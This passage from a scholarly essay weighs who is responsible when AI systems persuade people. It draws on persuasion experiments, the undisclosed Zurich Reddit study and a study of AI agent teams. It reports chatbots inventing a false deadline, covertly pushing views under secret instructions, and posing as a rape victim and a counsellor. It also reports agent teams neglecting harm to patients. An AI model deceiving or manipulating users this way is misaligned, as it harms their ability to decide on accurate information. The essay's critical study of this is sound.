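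Both studies also have problems with which participants they compared. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. These people may have been more suspicious in general and harder to persuade, and the AI group had no matching exclusion. The human label kept its advantage in several further checks, but these checks can't entirely rule out an effect of the exclusion. In the study by Boissin and colleagues, only 45% of those with an "expert" partner clearly described the partner as human afterwards, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding people who suspected an AI did not change the result.

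An average can also hide very different reactions to the same chatbot. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their analysis of published transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. Some participants resisted by attributing unflattering human qualities to the chatbot. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another thought it believed whatever anyone told it. Wardle and colleagues argue that users have their own theories about what a chatbot knows and whose interests it serves, so the same reply may seem like expertise to one person and a corporate script to another.

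### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users improve these theories with experience. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation measured how much influence the model still had by having it always disagree with the participant.

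In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. On the final question, the model that had been right on all four earlier questions persuaded participants 95% of the time, and the model that had been wrong on all four persuaded them 61% of the time. In the second experiment, participants did not learn the right answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%.

People had felt unsure about those final questions, so a third experiment used questions they had answered confidently and correctly. With feedback, the reliable model talked 67% of people out of the right answer and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

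The participants did use what they knew. The first conversations in the first two experiments covered questions they felt confident about, and in these the model persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Participants were much worse at judging the model's motives. In the first experiment, one group talked to a model that was always wrong because the researchers had instructed it to mislead them. That group rated honest mistakes and instructions to mislead as about equally likely explanations for the model's errors.

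In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared a model with human advisors. Participants adopted the model's assigned answer 83% of the time and a human's 65% of the time. Nearly all of those who talked to the model realised it was an AI. This evidently did not put them off, though it seems to have put off participants in the study by Ballot and colleagues. But the model's messages were about four times as long as the humans', so the experiment did not isolate the effect of knowing that the advisor was an AI.

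These experiments suggest that user vigilance is an unreliable safeguard. The woman could find out that the deadline was false only by coming back the next day, and she had no reason to do that once she had accepted the offer. She might use the chatbot for years without learning that it had misled her.

### Who brings up the subject

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. Outside an experiment, users decide what to talk about and when to stop. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much this matters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot, recruited registered voters from three American states to use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against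 the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without these instructions, but one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's attitudes vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the question about a $1,500 monthly payment had been a ballot proposal, the open conversation would have shifted 21% of votes and the stealth persuasion about 1%, too little to distinguish from no effect.

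One reason is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen it mentioned. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news and suggested economic topics on its home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Choosing other subjects therefore protected many users from an attempt at persuasion they knew nothing about.

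The mentions were also weak. Even after allowing for people who never received an argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard more arguments, but their views changed no more than other users' did. In a typical conversation, the sentences about basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

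The experiment does not show that hiding an aim makes persuasion less effective. The open conversation was also longer, stayed on one subject and came immediately before the researchers measured its effect. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, assistants with hidden objectives changed many people's choices, but those participants had come for advice on the decision the assistants were trying to influence. The audiobook customer had likewise asked about cancelling, so the company's chatbot did not have to wait weeks for a chance to persuade her.

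Users of the secretly persuasive chatbot were also slightly more likely than users of the ordinary one to think it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried this might lose some customers. But participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, so they may have been more alert than ordinary users.

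### Taking part without consenting

The company might say that the woman talked herself into staying, because she raised the subject, supplied the premise about wasted credits, trusted the chatbot and did not argue. A con artist could make a similar excuse, since the victims hand over the money themselves.

Fraud, unlike robbery, needs the victim to take part, but that hardly excuses it. A fraudster gets the victim to hand over the money by controlling what the victim believes. The victim does not consent, because consent requires a person to know roughly what is going on and to be able to refuse. The woman agreed to pay half price for six months, but she did not agree to let anyone hurry her with an invented deadline. Nobody could knowingly agree to that and still feel hurried.

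The person who is persuaded is causally responsible because she takes part, but whether she is to blame depends on what she could reasonably have known and done, which varies a great deal between users.

Young children often don't realise that an advertisement is trying to sell them something, and they may think a friendly chatbot is their friend. They bring questions, trust and affection to the conversation, but they lack the judgement that consent requires. Telling them about the company's aims will not give them that judgement, so adults, including those who run the chatbot, have to protect them.

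People in distress may have sound judgement on most days but be unable to use it when they most need it. What they say to a chatbot can also put them at risk. Someone in despair may ask it to agree that things are hopeless, and so supply both the premise and the conclusion. The model that Williams and colleagues trained picked out such users. Signs of vulnerability should make a speaker more careful, so it would be perverse to treat them as a reason to put part of the blame on the user. Harm to vulnerable users has already led to lawsuits.

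Even a calm and capable adult can't allow for an aim she has no way of discovering. The woman could guess that an audiobook company would like to keep her subscription. A user of a general-purpose chatbot with secret instructions about basic income has no such clue, and a vague impression of bias wouldn't tell him which statements to doubt. Disclosure would help him more than it would help a child, because he lacks only the information.

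### Standing as a reasoner

Leaving users out of the explanation would be the surest way to avoid blaming them, but it would also disregard their reasons. Gorgias defended Helen this way, and in his defence it hardly matters what she thought of anything Paris told her. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson called the general form of this an objective attitude, which means seeing someone as a case to manage or treat instead of a person to argue with. This attitude may be appropriate towards a small child or a seriously ill person. Taking it towards every user would deny ordinary adults their standing as people who have reasons and can answer for them.

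A person who gives up a long-held conspiracy theory after reading good evidence against it deserves some credit. In *Just the Facts*, the chatbot lost most of its influence when it could not use evidence and reasoning, which suggests that the people who changed their minds were responding to reasons. It would be condescending to give the chatbot all the credit. By the same reasoning, users bear some responsibility when they accept a bad argument that they could easily have checked.

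This makes a user's responsibility depend on what she could inspect. If the woman stayed for the credits and later regretted it, that was her own decision, because she could judge the credits for herself, but she had no such chance with the deadline.

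## The network of people, machines and platforms

The two companies, the model, the message and the woman herself each did some of the persuading. Several theories in rhetoric and the social sciences hold that people, software, rules and objects persuade together, and that no single one of them is the persuader.

### Latour, Bennett and Rickert

Actor-network theory, co-founded by the French sociologist Bruno Latour, defines an actor as anything that makes a difference to what happens, whether or not it can intend anything. A network is the set of links through which actors affect one another. Jung (2014) explains in *Systems Rhetoric* that, under this theory, researchers should trace the links before choosing an explanation, because if they start with one, everything seems to fit it too easily. Someone who assumes from the start that companies manipulate customers will probably see manipulation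 in the audiobook case and may never look at the web page.

Latour gives an example about persuasion in *Technology Is Society Made Durable* (1991). A hotel manager wants guests to leave their keys at the desk when they go out. Asking them and putting up a notice have limited success, so the manager attaches a heavy weight to each key. Most guests now hand in their keys because they want the weight out of their pockets, not because the manager has persuaded them.

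Latour also distinguished intermediaries, which pass something on unchanged, from mediators, which alter it. The audiobook company's wish to keep subscribers passed through a system prompt, a model and a web page before it reached the woman. The model was clearly a mediator, because the company asked it to make every reasonable effort and it produced a false deadline. The page may have been one too, since she might have cancelled without asking if there had been a cancel button beside the chat window.

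The political theorist Jane Bennett calls such a collection of people and things an assemblage, and argues that the assemblage itself acts. Its effects are emergent, meaning they differ from the sum of what the parts would do separately. Her main case in *Vibrant Matter* (2010) is the power cut that left about 50 million people in North America without electricity in August 2003. Power companies, deregulation, a brush fire and the behaviour of electricity all contributed. On this view, a polite model, a sales target and a training text full of advertisements may each be fairly harmless, and the false deadline came from combining them. OpenAI explained GPT-4o's flattery in a similar way, saying that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

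In *Ambient Rhetoric* (2013), the rhetoric scholar Thomas Rickert argues that people's surroundings affect them and make them open to persuasion before anyone speaks. If the woman was tired and at home in the evening, with her card details saved and a friendly chat window open, these conditions had done much to persuade her before she read a word.

Rickert objects on this basis to Miller's view that agency arises when speaker and audience attribute it to each other. If she is right, he argues, everything nonhuman is mere setting until a person chooses to recognise it. He thinks that agency comes first and that attributing it is only a small part of the matter. Shirley and Colton reply in *The Moral Act of Attributing Agency to Nonhumans* that both can be right. Agency may exist before anyone attributes it, but attributing it is still a moral act, and people can feel betrayed over it, as the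 followers of Horse_ebooks did. I think this works, but it keeps only Miller's claim about morality and gives up her claim that attribution produces agency.

### Intention and probability

These three theories are older than chatbots built on large language models. Markus Gottschling addresses language models specifically, and describes writing with one as a "double articulation" of human intention and machine probability. He takes the term from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, and uses it to mean that intention and probability shape each other so closely that nobody can separate them in the finished text. A person asks for something, the model supplies likely words, and those words influence what the person wants next. Gottschling therefore rejects the choice between seeing the model as a neutral tool and seeing it as an autonomous agent.

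The machine's side also contains human intentions. In *Towards Rhetorical AI Literacy*, Gottschling calls these "co-intentionalities" and finds them in the biases of the training text, developers' design decisions and the feedback used in post-training. Yet he also writes that responsibility for a model's outputs "rests entirely with users", by which he means people who draft a text with a chatbot and can correct it or throw it away before anyone else sees it. They are closer to deployers than to the woman with the audiobooks, who received a finished reply.

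### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to try to change people's minds on r/changemyview, a community of almost four million members on the discussion site Reddit. People post an opinion there, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers ran accounts that posted AI-written comments without disclosing that AI had written them. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their draft report, describes how the system worked.

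1. A model filtered out posts that nobody could answer without knowledge of events after December 2023.
2. Software randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three treatments. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a version of GPT-4o with extra training on old comments that had earned deltas.
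3. The system generated 16 possible replies, and a model judged them in a knockout tournament.
4. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, usually of about 15 minutes. The researchers say that one of them reviewed every comment for harmful or unethical content.

The models given only the post earned deltas for 16.8% of their comments. With personal details added, the rate was 18.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. The version trained on the forum's own successful comments had a rate of 9.0%, and people's direct replies had a rate of 2.7%. According to the researchers, no user voiced suspicion that an AI had written the comments.

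These figures probably overstate the models' persuasiveness somewhat. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but could use only 478 because the others had since disappeared from the forum, and nobody knows how those posters would have responded. Each AI comment was the best of 16 attempts, whereas the human figure includes hasty comments. A delta also shows only that someone publicly credited a comment, not that their new opinion lasted.

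The forum's moderators revealed the experiment on 26 April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. iAfrica reports that there were more than 1,700 comments and that the researchers' instructions suggested the models disregard ethical concerns. One of those instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

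The people and organisations involved described their own parts very differently.

| Party | What it did | How it described its part |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Designed the system, ran the accounts and reviewed the comments | Apologised for breaking the forum's rules, but considered the subject important enough to justify it |
| University ethics board | Approved the study, then investigated it and warned the lead researcher | Called the risks minimal and said that blocking publication was outside its powers |
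| Models | Profiled posters, wrote comments and picked the winners | Gave no account |
| Moderators | Ran the forum, revealed the experiment and complained to the university | Said they gladly help researchers who ask first |
| Reddit | Hosted the forum | Presented itself as the wronged party and considered legal action |
| Posters and readers | Read the comments, argued back and awarded deltas | Some wrote about their loss of trust |

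Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes the moderators' phrase "psychological manipulation". 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that Ben Lee, Reddit's top lawyer, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". The university's ethics board had thought it disproportionate to suppress the findings, but the university later told 404 Media that it was investigating and that the results would not be published.

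The theories of Latour and Bennett help to explain the experiment's success. The researchers depended on the forum's customs and on pseudonymous accounts, which let an invented trauma counsellor pass unchallenged. The forum's earlier debaters also contributed unknowingly, because their winning comments became training data. The theories also help to explain the harm. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. That damage reached members who had never read the comments, so an analysis of individual conversations would miss it.

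A network analysis helps less in deciding who should answer for the lies. The researchers told the moderators, apparently to reassure them, that they "did not write any comments" themselves but had checked each one. But someone who reads a false claim to be a rape survivor and lets it be posted has adopted it, much as a politician adopts a ghostwriter's speech. The models were less to blame than a human assistant who invented the same stories unprompted, because their instructions contained a false assurance of consent.

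### Who supplies the audience

The forum also gave the researchers a willing audience. People go to r/changemyview to hear arguments against their views, and its rules require every direct reply to challenge the post in some way. Elsewhere, persuaders first have to get people's attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that this is why models that beat expert humans in experiments have had so little visible effect in the world. Unlike participants in an experiment, voters and social media users haven't agreed to read long, detailed messages.

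Before the 2026 midterm elections in the United States, one campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that only 1.7% of those it targeted replied. If everyone who replied had moved by 10 points, a typical result in the large experiments, the average shift among all the voters targeted would have been 0.17 points. Foreign propagandists have also struggled to reach people. None of the five covert operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such material spreads. Tadepalli notes that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

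Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans lost badly. In key races the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. But these were advertisements made with AI rather than conversations with it, and nobody can say how the Republicans would have done without them.

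Simon also thinks getting attention is harder than persuading. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional means, including the cost of reaching people. That is a useful saving for a campaign, though much smaller than the laboratory results might suggest. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on two of the large experiments, puts the effect of ordinary political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice.

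The Zurich experiment is the best evidence on the other side, because the posters were not recruited or paid and did not know they were in a study. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) compares it with an OpenAI test in which contractors rated arguments of the same kind. GPT-4o's arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile of human ones in that test, while the Zurich accounts reached the 98th, though the first figure is based on ratings and the second on deltas. Linch is more impressed by how readily the models lied, and considers the experiment more realistic because it was unethical, as real manipulation would be. Even so, Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects and places current systems somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional in persuasiveness.

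Other evidence supports the same conclusion as the Zurich experiment, but less strongly. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that a model could raise real donations, although Linch objects that people were giving away fractions of a pound. The eight-week experiment in stealth persuasion had very little effect, partly because the subject seldom came up.

I find the argument from scarce attention convincing for campaigns and propagandists, who have to interrupt people. It applies much less to a company whose customers start the conversation, as the woman with the audiobooks did. Tadepalli also deliberately leaves out an AI that controls what a platform recommends, which would allocate attention instead of competing for it.

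This evidence supports the network account more than any of the theories does. Similar models can move people by ten points in an experiment and hardly at all by text message, so part of their persuasive power must belong to whoever provides the audience.

### Teams of AI agents

Several models increasingly share the machine's side of the work, as they did in Zurich, and responsibility can get lost among them too. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out a task by themselves, with teams of agents that all ran on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required them to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep costs below a level that made this impossible,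 so they had to choose between the two.

A single agent did all the work, while in the team a project manager divided the job among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with the two weaker models.

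The explanation appears to be diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in human bystanders who fail to help because others are present. Another model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues allowed for those three behaviours. No agent had bad intentions, and each kept to its own assignment, which is usually what people want from an agent.

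The most effective change was to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. This combination brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent. Reviewing each other's work did not close the gap, and neither did telling every programmer they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety.

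The evidence is less clear for a second task, which involved a program that recommended news articles and had to trade readership against misinformation. Teams again did worse, but Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Naming a lead and writing down the requirements still worked best. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and none of the agents was trying to change a person's mind in conversation. The findings still matter to a business that splits its customer service among several agents, because an agent that checks prices and one that writes replies may each assume that the other is looking out for false deadlines.

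### Blame in a network

The main objection to the network account is that it spreads agency so widely that no one can be blamed. A theory that counts anything that makes a difference as an actor has to include both the ethics board and the posting delay in the Zurich experiment, though only the board could have refused. In a criticism of Miller that Jung quotes, Cooper insists that "deeds are always done by someone", and that replacing the doer with a diffuse force leaves no basis for holding anyone responsible. Philosophers call a related difficulty the problem of many hands.

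Bennett largely accepts the consequence. She writes that individuals are "simply incapable of bearing full responsibility for their effects". She would like to name corporate greed as the real culprit in the 2003 blackout, but does not think she honestly can. That scruple may be admirable in a scholar, but a power company could easily use it to deflect blame. The audiobook company could likewise tell the woman that an assemblage had kept her subscribed, and it would seem to owe her less with each party it added to the list.

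Bennett defends her view by arguing that it gives investigators more places to look for the sources of harm. That is true, and anyone investigating the Zurich experiment should examine the false statement about consent as well as the comments. But finding a source of harm does not hold anyone to account for it. Bennett also suggests that a person's ethical responsibility may now lie in how they respond to the assemblages they are part of. The instruction that made every programmer in the AI team responsible for everything was similar, and it failed. The comparison proves little because AI agents are not people, but it suggests that a duty works better when it belongs to someone in particular.

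Jung objects to the idea of finding oneself in an assemblage because it makes entry sound accidental, when people enter a system in particular ways and others never get in. Drawing on the feminist theorist Sara Ahmed, Jung argues that institutions let some people move easily while others run into a wall that the first group cannot see. Jung also cites a warning, from a study of technology that lets parents watch their premature babies, that treating humans and nonhumans alike tends to hide inequalities among the humans. A theory of systems therefore has to account for power and for how each person became part of the system. Jung also wants to keep the simple idea that one person makes something happen, because it lets us notice who deserves praise or blame.

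The parties that Bennett's account treats alike differ in how they entered the network. The researchers chose to enter the forum and decided who else would be in the experiment. The posters had chosen to debate with other people, but not to be experimental subjects. The researchers excluded the moderators, who could have objected, by not asking them. In the audiobook case, the woman came to the website freely, but the company had decided what she would find there and what information the chatbot would have about her.

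Jung's answer is an improvement, but it isn't sufficient. Jung writes about how scholars choose their theories and offers no rule for dividing blame. A party can also have power over a network without being at fault. Reddit had more power over the forum than anyone, since it could have closed it, but there is no sign that it knew about the experiment. To blame a party, we need to ask what it knew and what it could have done differently. The researchers are easy to judge because they set the terms, reviewed the comments and could have stopped at any time. The audiobook case is harder because the developer had power over the model's habits and the company had power over its instructions, but neither knew about the deadline.

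## Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer, user and model

Both companies in the audiobook case could truthfully say they knew nothing about the false deadline. Officials and managers have long used the same defence. In *The Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson called the underlying difficulty the problem of many hands. Because many people contribute in many ways to what an organisation does, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result.

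### Many hands and their excuses

Blaming individuals for an organisation's failures may punish people who could not have prevented them, while blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or excuses them all. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson argues that the ordinary standards for judging individuals still work in many such cases if we stop accepting some familiar excuses. By those standards, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

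One excuse is that somebody else would have done the same. An engineer who set the rewards for the chatbot's model might say that a colleague would have chosen the same ones. Thompson answers that if this excuses the engineer, it also excuses anyone who could have taken the engineer's place, so nobody would be responsible for something that people plainly did.

Ignorance is no excuse either if deliberate or negligent. An executive, like the shop owner who rewards assistants for keeping customers, needs to foresee only the kinds of mistake that any competent official would expect. The audiobook company also can't excuse itself by saying it had no choice because only a few companies sell good models. It could at least have told the model not to invent terms, and people who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all their options.

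Thompson concedes that under these standards, the blame individuals deserve may add up to much less than the harm. If false deadlines cost a million customers £36 each, the total would be far out of proportion to the carelessness of the few people who didn't think to forbid them. Braham and van Hees divide this problem into responsibility voids, where nobody is responsible for the outcome, and fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. The false deadline looks like fragmented responsibility, with the developer responsible for a model that makes things up and the deployer for using it in a way that encouraged this.

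### Responsibility gaps

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn make the problem worse because people can lose the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

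A manufacturer cannot write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what they do.

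The argument fits the audiobook chatbot less well than it fits the lift. The chatbot's model was trained before the sale and has not changed since, so the developer could have tested it with ten thousand questions about cancelling and counted the false deadlines. Matthias also allows, in a footnote, that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning lift without a proper warning. By the same principle, a developer that knows its model makes misleading claims when given a sales target should tell the businesses that rent it. If the developer does so, much of the control passes to those businesses, as it does to the owner of a candle.

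In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) object that Matthias described only one gap, in culpability, or blame for wrongdoing, and they add three more. A gap in moral accountability opens when people cannot explain their conduct to one another, as when a doctor cannot say why her software diagnosed a disease. A gap in public accountability opens when a public body cannot justify its decisions because they depend on a private contractor's software. A gap in active responsibility opens when the people who build or use a system don't see preventing harm as their job, or are unable or unwilling to do it.

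There may be no gap in culpability over the false deadline if the companies ought to have foreseen it. There is certainly a gap in moral accountability, because nobody at either company can tell the woman why the chatbot wrote "tonight". Public accountability doesn't arise for an audiobook company, though it would if a city council's chatbot talked residents out of appealing against parking fines. The problem probably began with a gap in active responsibility. The developer's engineers may have thought that honesty towards subscribers was their client's concern, and the client may have assumed that a reputable model would not lie.

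Some philosophers think a few gaps in culpability are acceptable. Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse even though their builders took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comparison assumes we already agree on which precautions are reasonable for AI, when that is the question in dispute. For chatbots, some precautions are by now fairly obvious, such as an instruction to argue only accurately, which removed most of the false claims in the experiment by Costello and colleagues.

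Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, denies that there is a responsibility gap. In his view, people are responsible for a harm if they owe its victims an account of what they did and why. They owe this account if they helped cause the harm and already had a duty to guard against it, even if they were not at fault. His example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him.

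By this test, both companies and the people who tested the model owe the woman an answer. She doesn't owe anyone an answer, because she had no duty to guard against the chatbot's falsehoods. Kiener concludes that AI leaves us with too many responsible parties rather than none. However, he accepts that an answer may be as short as "I did my best and failed", so owing an answer doesn't settle who is to blame or who should pay.

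### The moral crumple zone

When no one is clearly responsible for a failure, blame tends to fall on the person closest to it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people who operate automated systems often absorb blame in a similar way, but they protect the technology's reputation at their own expense.

One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Plant managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe that helped start the accident. The newspapers blamed human error, meaning errors by the operators, not by the managers or designers.

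Something similar happened in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle. Press coverage soon focused on the safety driver, who had been looking down. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have prevented the collision, was switched off.

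Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had spent months on the case before the public heard of it. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly when publicity comes before investigation, and when operators are formally in charge of a system they cannot really control.

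The audiobook chatbot has no operator, so the person closest to it is the customer. Elish extends her idea to outsiders, such as the drivers who ran into the back of Google's cautious test cars and took the blame. Suppose the chat window carries a notice that AI can make mistakes and that customers should check important information, and the company points to this notice when the woman complains. The company has in effect made her the chatbot's supervisor, although she cannot see its instructions or the real terms of the offer. Elish finds a similar contradiction in Elon Musk's 2015 remarks that drivers using Tesla's Autosteer could almost take their hands off the wheel but had to keep them there.

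### The subscription under five accounts

The table applies each account of who persuaded the woman to the false deadline.

| Account | Who caused her decision | Who is to blame | Who must repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and deployer as speakers | The two companies, through training and instructions | The deployer, for a careless instruction, and the developer if it should have found the habit in testing | The deployer refunds her and the developer corrects the model |
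| The model as speaker | The model, which picked the reasons and added the deadline | The companies, because the model cannot answer for what it did | The developer retrains the model, which cannot retrain itself, and the deployer refunds her |
| The message | The false deadline, together with the true points about credits and novels | Whoever let the text go out unchecked | The deployer, which can correct the text and refund her |
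| The user | The woman, who supplied the premises and decided | Nobody for the credits, and for the deadline whoever misled her | The deployer, which can tell her the facts and let her choose again |
| The network | All of them together, with the web page and the terms of the offer | Nobody, until someone asks what each party knew and could have done | Whoever can change a link in the network, starting with the deployer |

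The accounts differ most on what persuaded the customer and least on how to compensate her. Someone who thinks the model persuaded her and someone who thinks the wording did would both send her to the audiobook company for a refund, so she need not wait for the theoretical dispute to be resolved. Blame depends on what the companies knew and could have done, which cannot be determined from any of the accounts alone.

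### A calculation with invented figures

Some computer scientists have tried to quantify each party's contribution. Suppose the audiobook company tests its chatbot on large groups of customers and measures how strongly they agree, from 0 to 100, that they should keep the subscription. It varies three factors: whether the developer tuned the model to please people, whether the deployer instructed it to keep customers, and whether the user told it about her listening. It compares each group with customers whose chatbot had none of the three. All the figures are invented.

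| Factors present | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Tuning | 1 |
| Instruction | 3 |
| Disclosures | 0 |
| Tuning and instruction | 8 |
| Tuning and disclosures | 2 |
| Instruction and disclosures | 5 |
| All three | 12 |

Removing one factor at a time and adding up the losses overstates the total effect. Removing the tuning lowers the effect from 12 points to 5, a loss of 7. Removing the instruction instead loses 10 points, and removing the disclosures loses 4. These losses add up to 21 points, more than the whole effect, because the factors strengthen one another and the sum counts their joint effects more than once. Starting with no factors and adding each one alone gives too low a total, since the gains of 1, 3 and 0 points leave out the joint effects and add up to only 4.

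The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, solves this problem. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), it was originally meant to divide the proceeds of a joint venture fairly among the producers. The method is to add the factors one by one in every possible order and average how much each one adds when it joins.

| Order of adding the factors | Tuning adds | Instruction adds | Disclosures add |
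|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning, instruction, disclosures | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Tuning, disclosures, instruction | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Instruction, tuning, disclosures | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Instruction, disclosures, tuning | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Disclosures, tuning, instruction | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Disclosures, instruction, tuning | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **3.8** | **6.3** | **1.8** |

The averages add up to 12, apart from rounding. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the same method to divide a group's blame among its members. They want the shares to add up to the group's total, members who contribute equally to get equal shares, and nobody's share to fall when their contributions rise. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent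 Systems* (2026) assigns responsibility in systems where chance affects the outcome, as it does when a chatbot chooses its words.

By this method the woman's disclosures produced 1.8 of the 12 points, but it would be absurd to give her 15% of the blame. She had to describe her situation to get useful advice. If a doctor used a patient's symptoms to frighten her into a needless operation, her description of them would be one of the causes, but she would have done nothing wrong. A larger contribution is a good reason for a larger share of profits, but not of blame, because someone can contribute a lot to a harm and be entirely innocent. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reports a related complaint, that the Shapley value may assign more blame to whoever did more of a shared task.

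Each party's share of responsibility also depends on the baseline, the state of affairs from which the calculation starts. Each party can treat its own contribution as part of the baseline and divide responsibility only for what the others added.

| What counts as normal | Tuning | Instruction | Disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 3.8 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| The developer's tuning | – | 8.5 | 2.5 |
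| The deployer's instruction | 6.0 | – | 3.0 |
| The user's disclosures | 4.5 | 7.5 | – |

A developer could argue that every chatbot has some tuning, so the calculation should start from a tuned model. The 1 point that tuning produces alone then drops out, and the other two factors divide the remaining 11. The audiobook company could equally argue that every business tries to keep its customers. The measurements are consistent with every row. There is a good case for the last row, because customers are entitled to describe their situation when they ask for advice, but that is a moral judgement about who did something out of the ordinary. The calculation can't settle such judgements, because people have to make them before they can start it.

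The shares also depend on how the parties are counted. Suppose an outside agency drafted the instruction and the company approved it, and neither step would have had any effect without the other. Counting them as two parties raises their combined share from 6.3 to 7.5 and lowers the developer's from 3.8 to 3.1, although the chatbot is the same. As *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out, such values compare the parties only within a given model of the situation.

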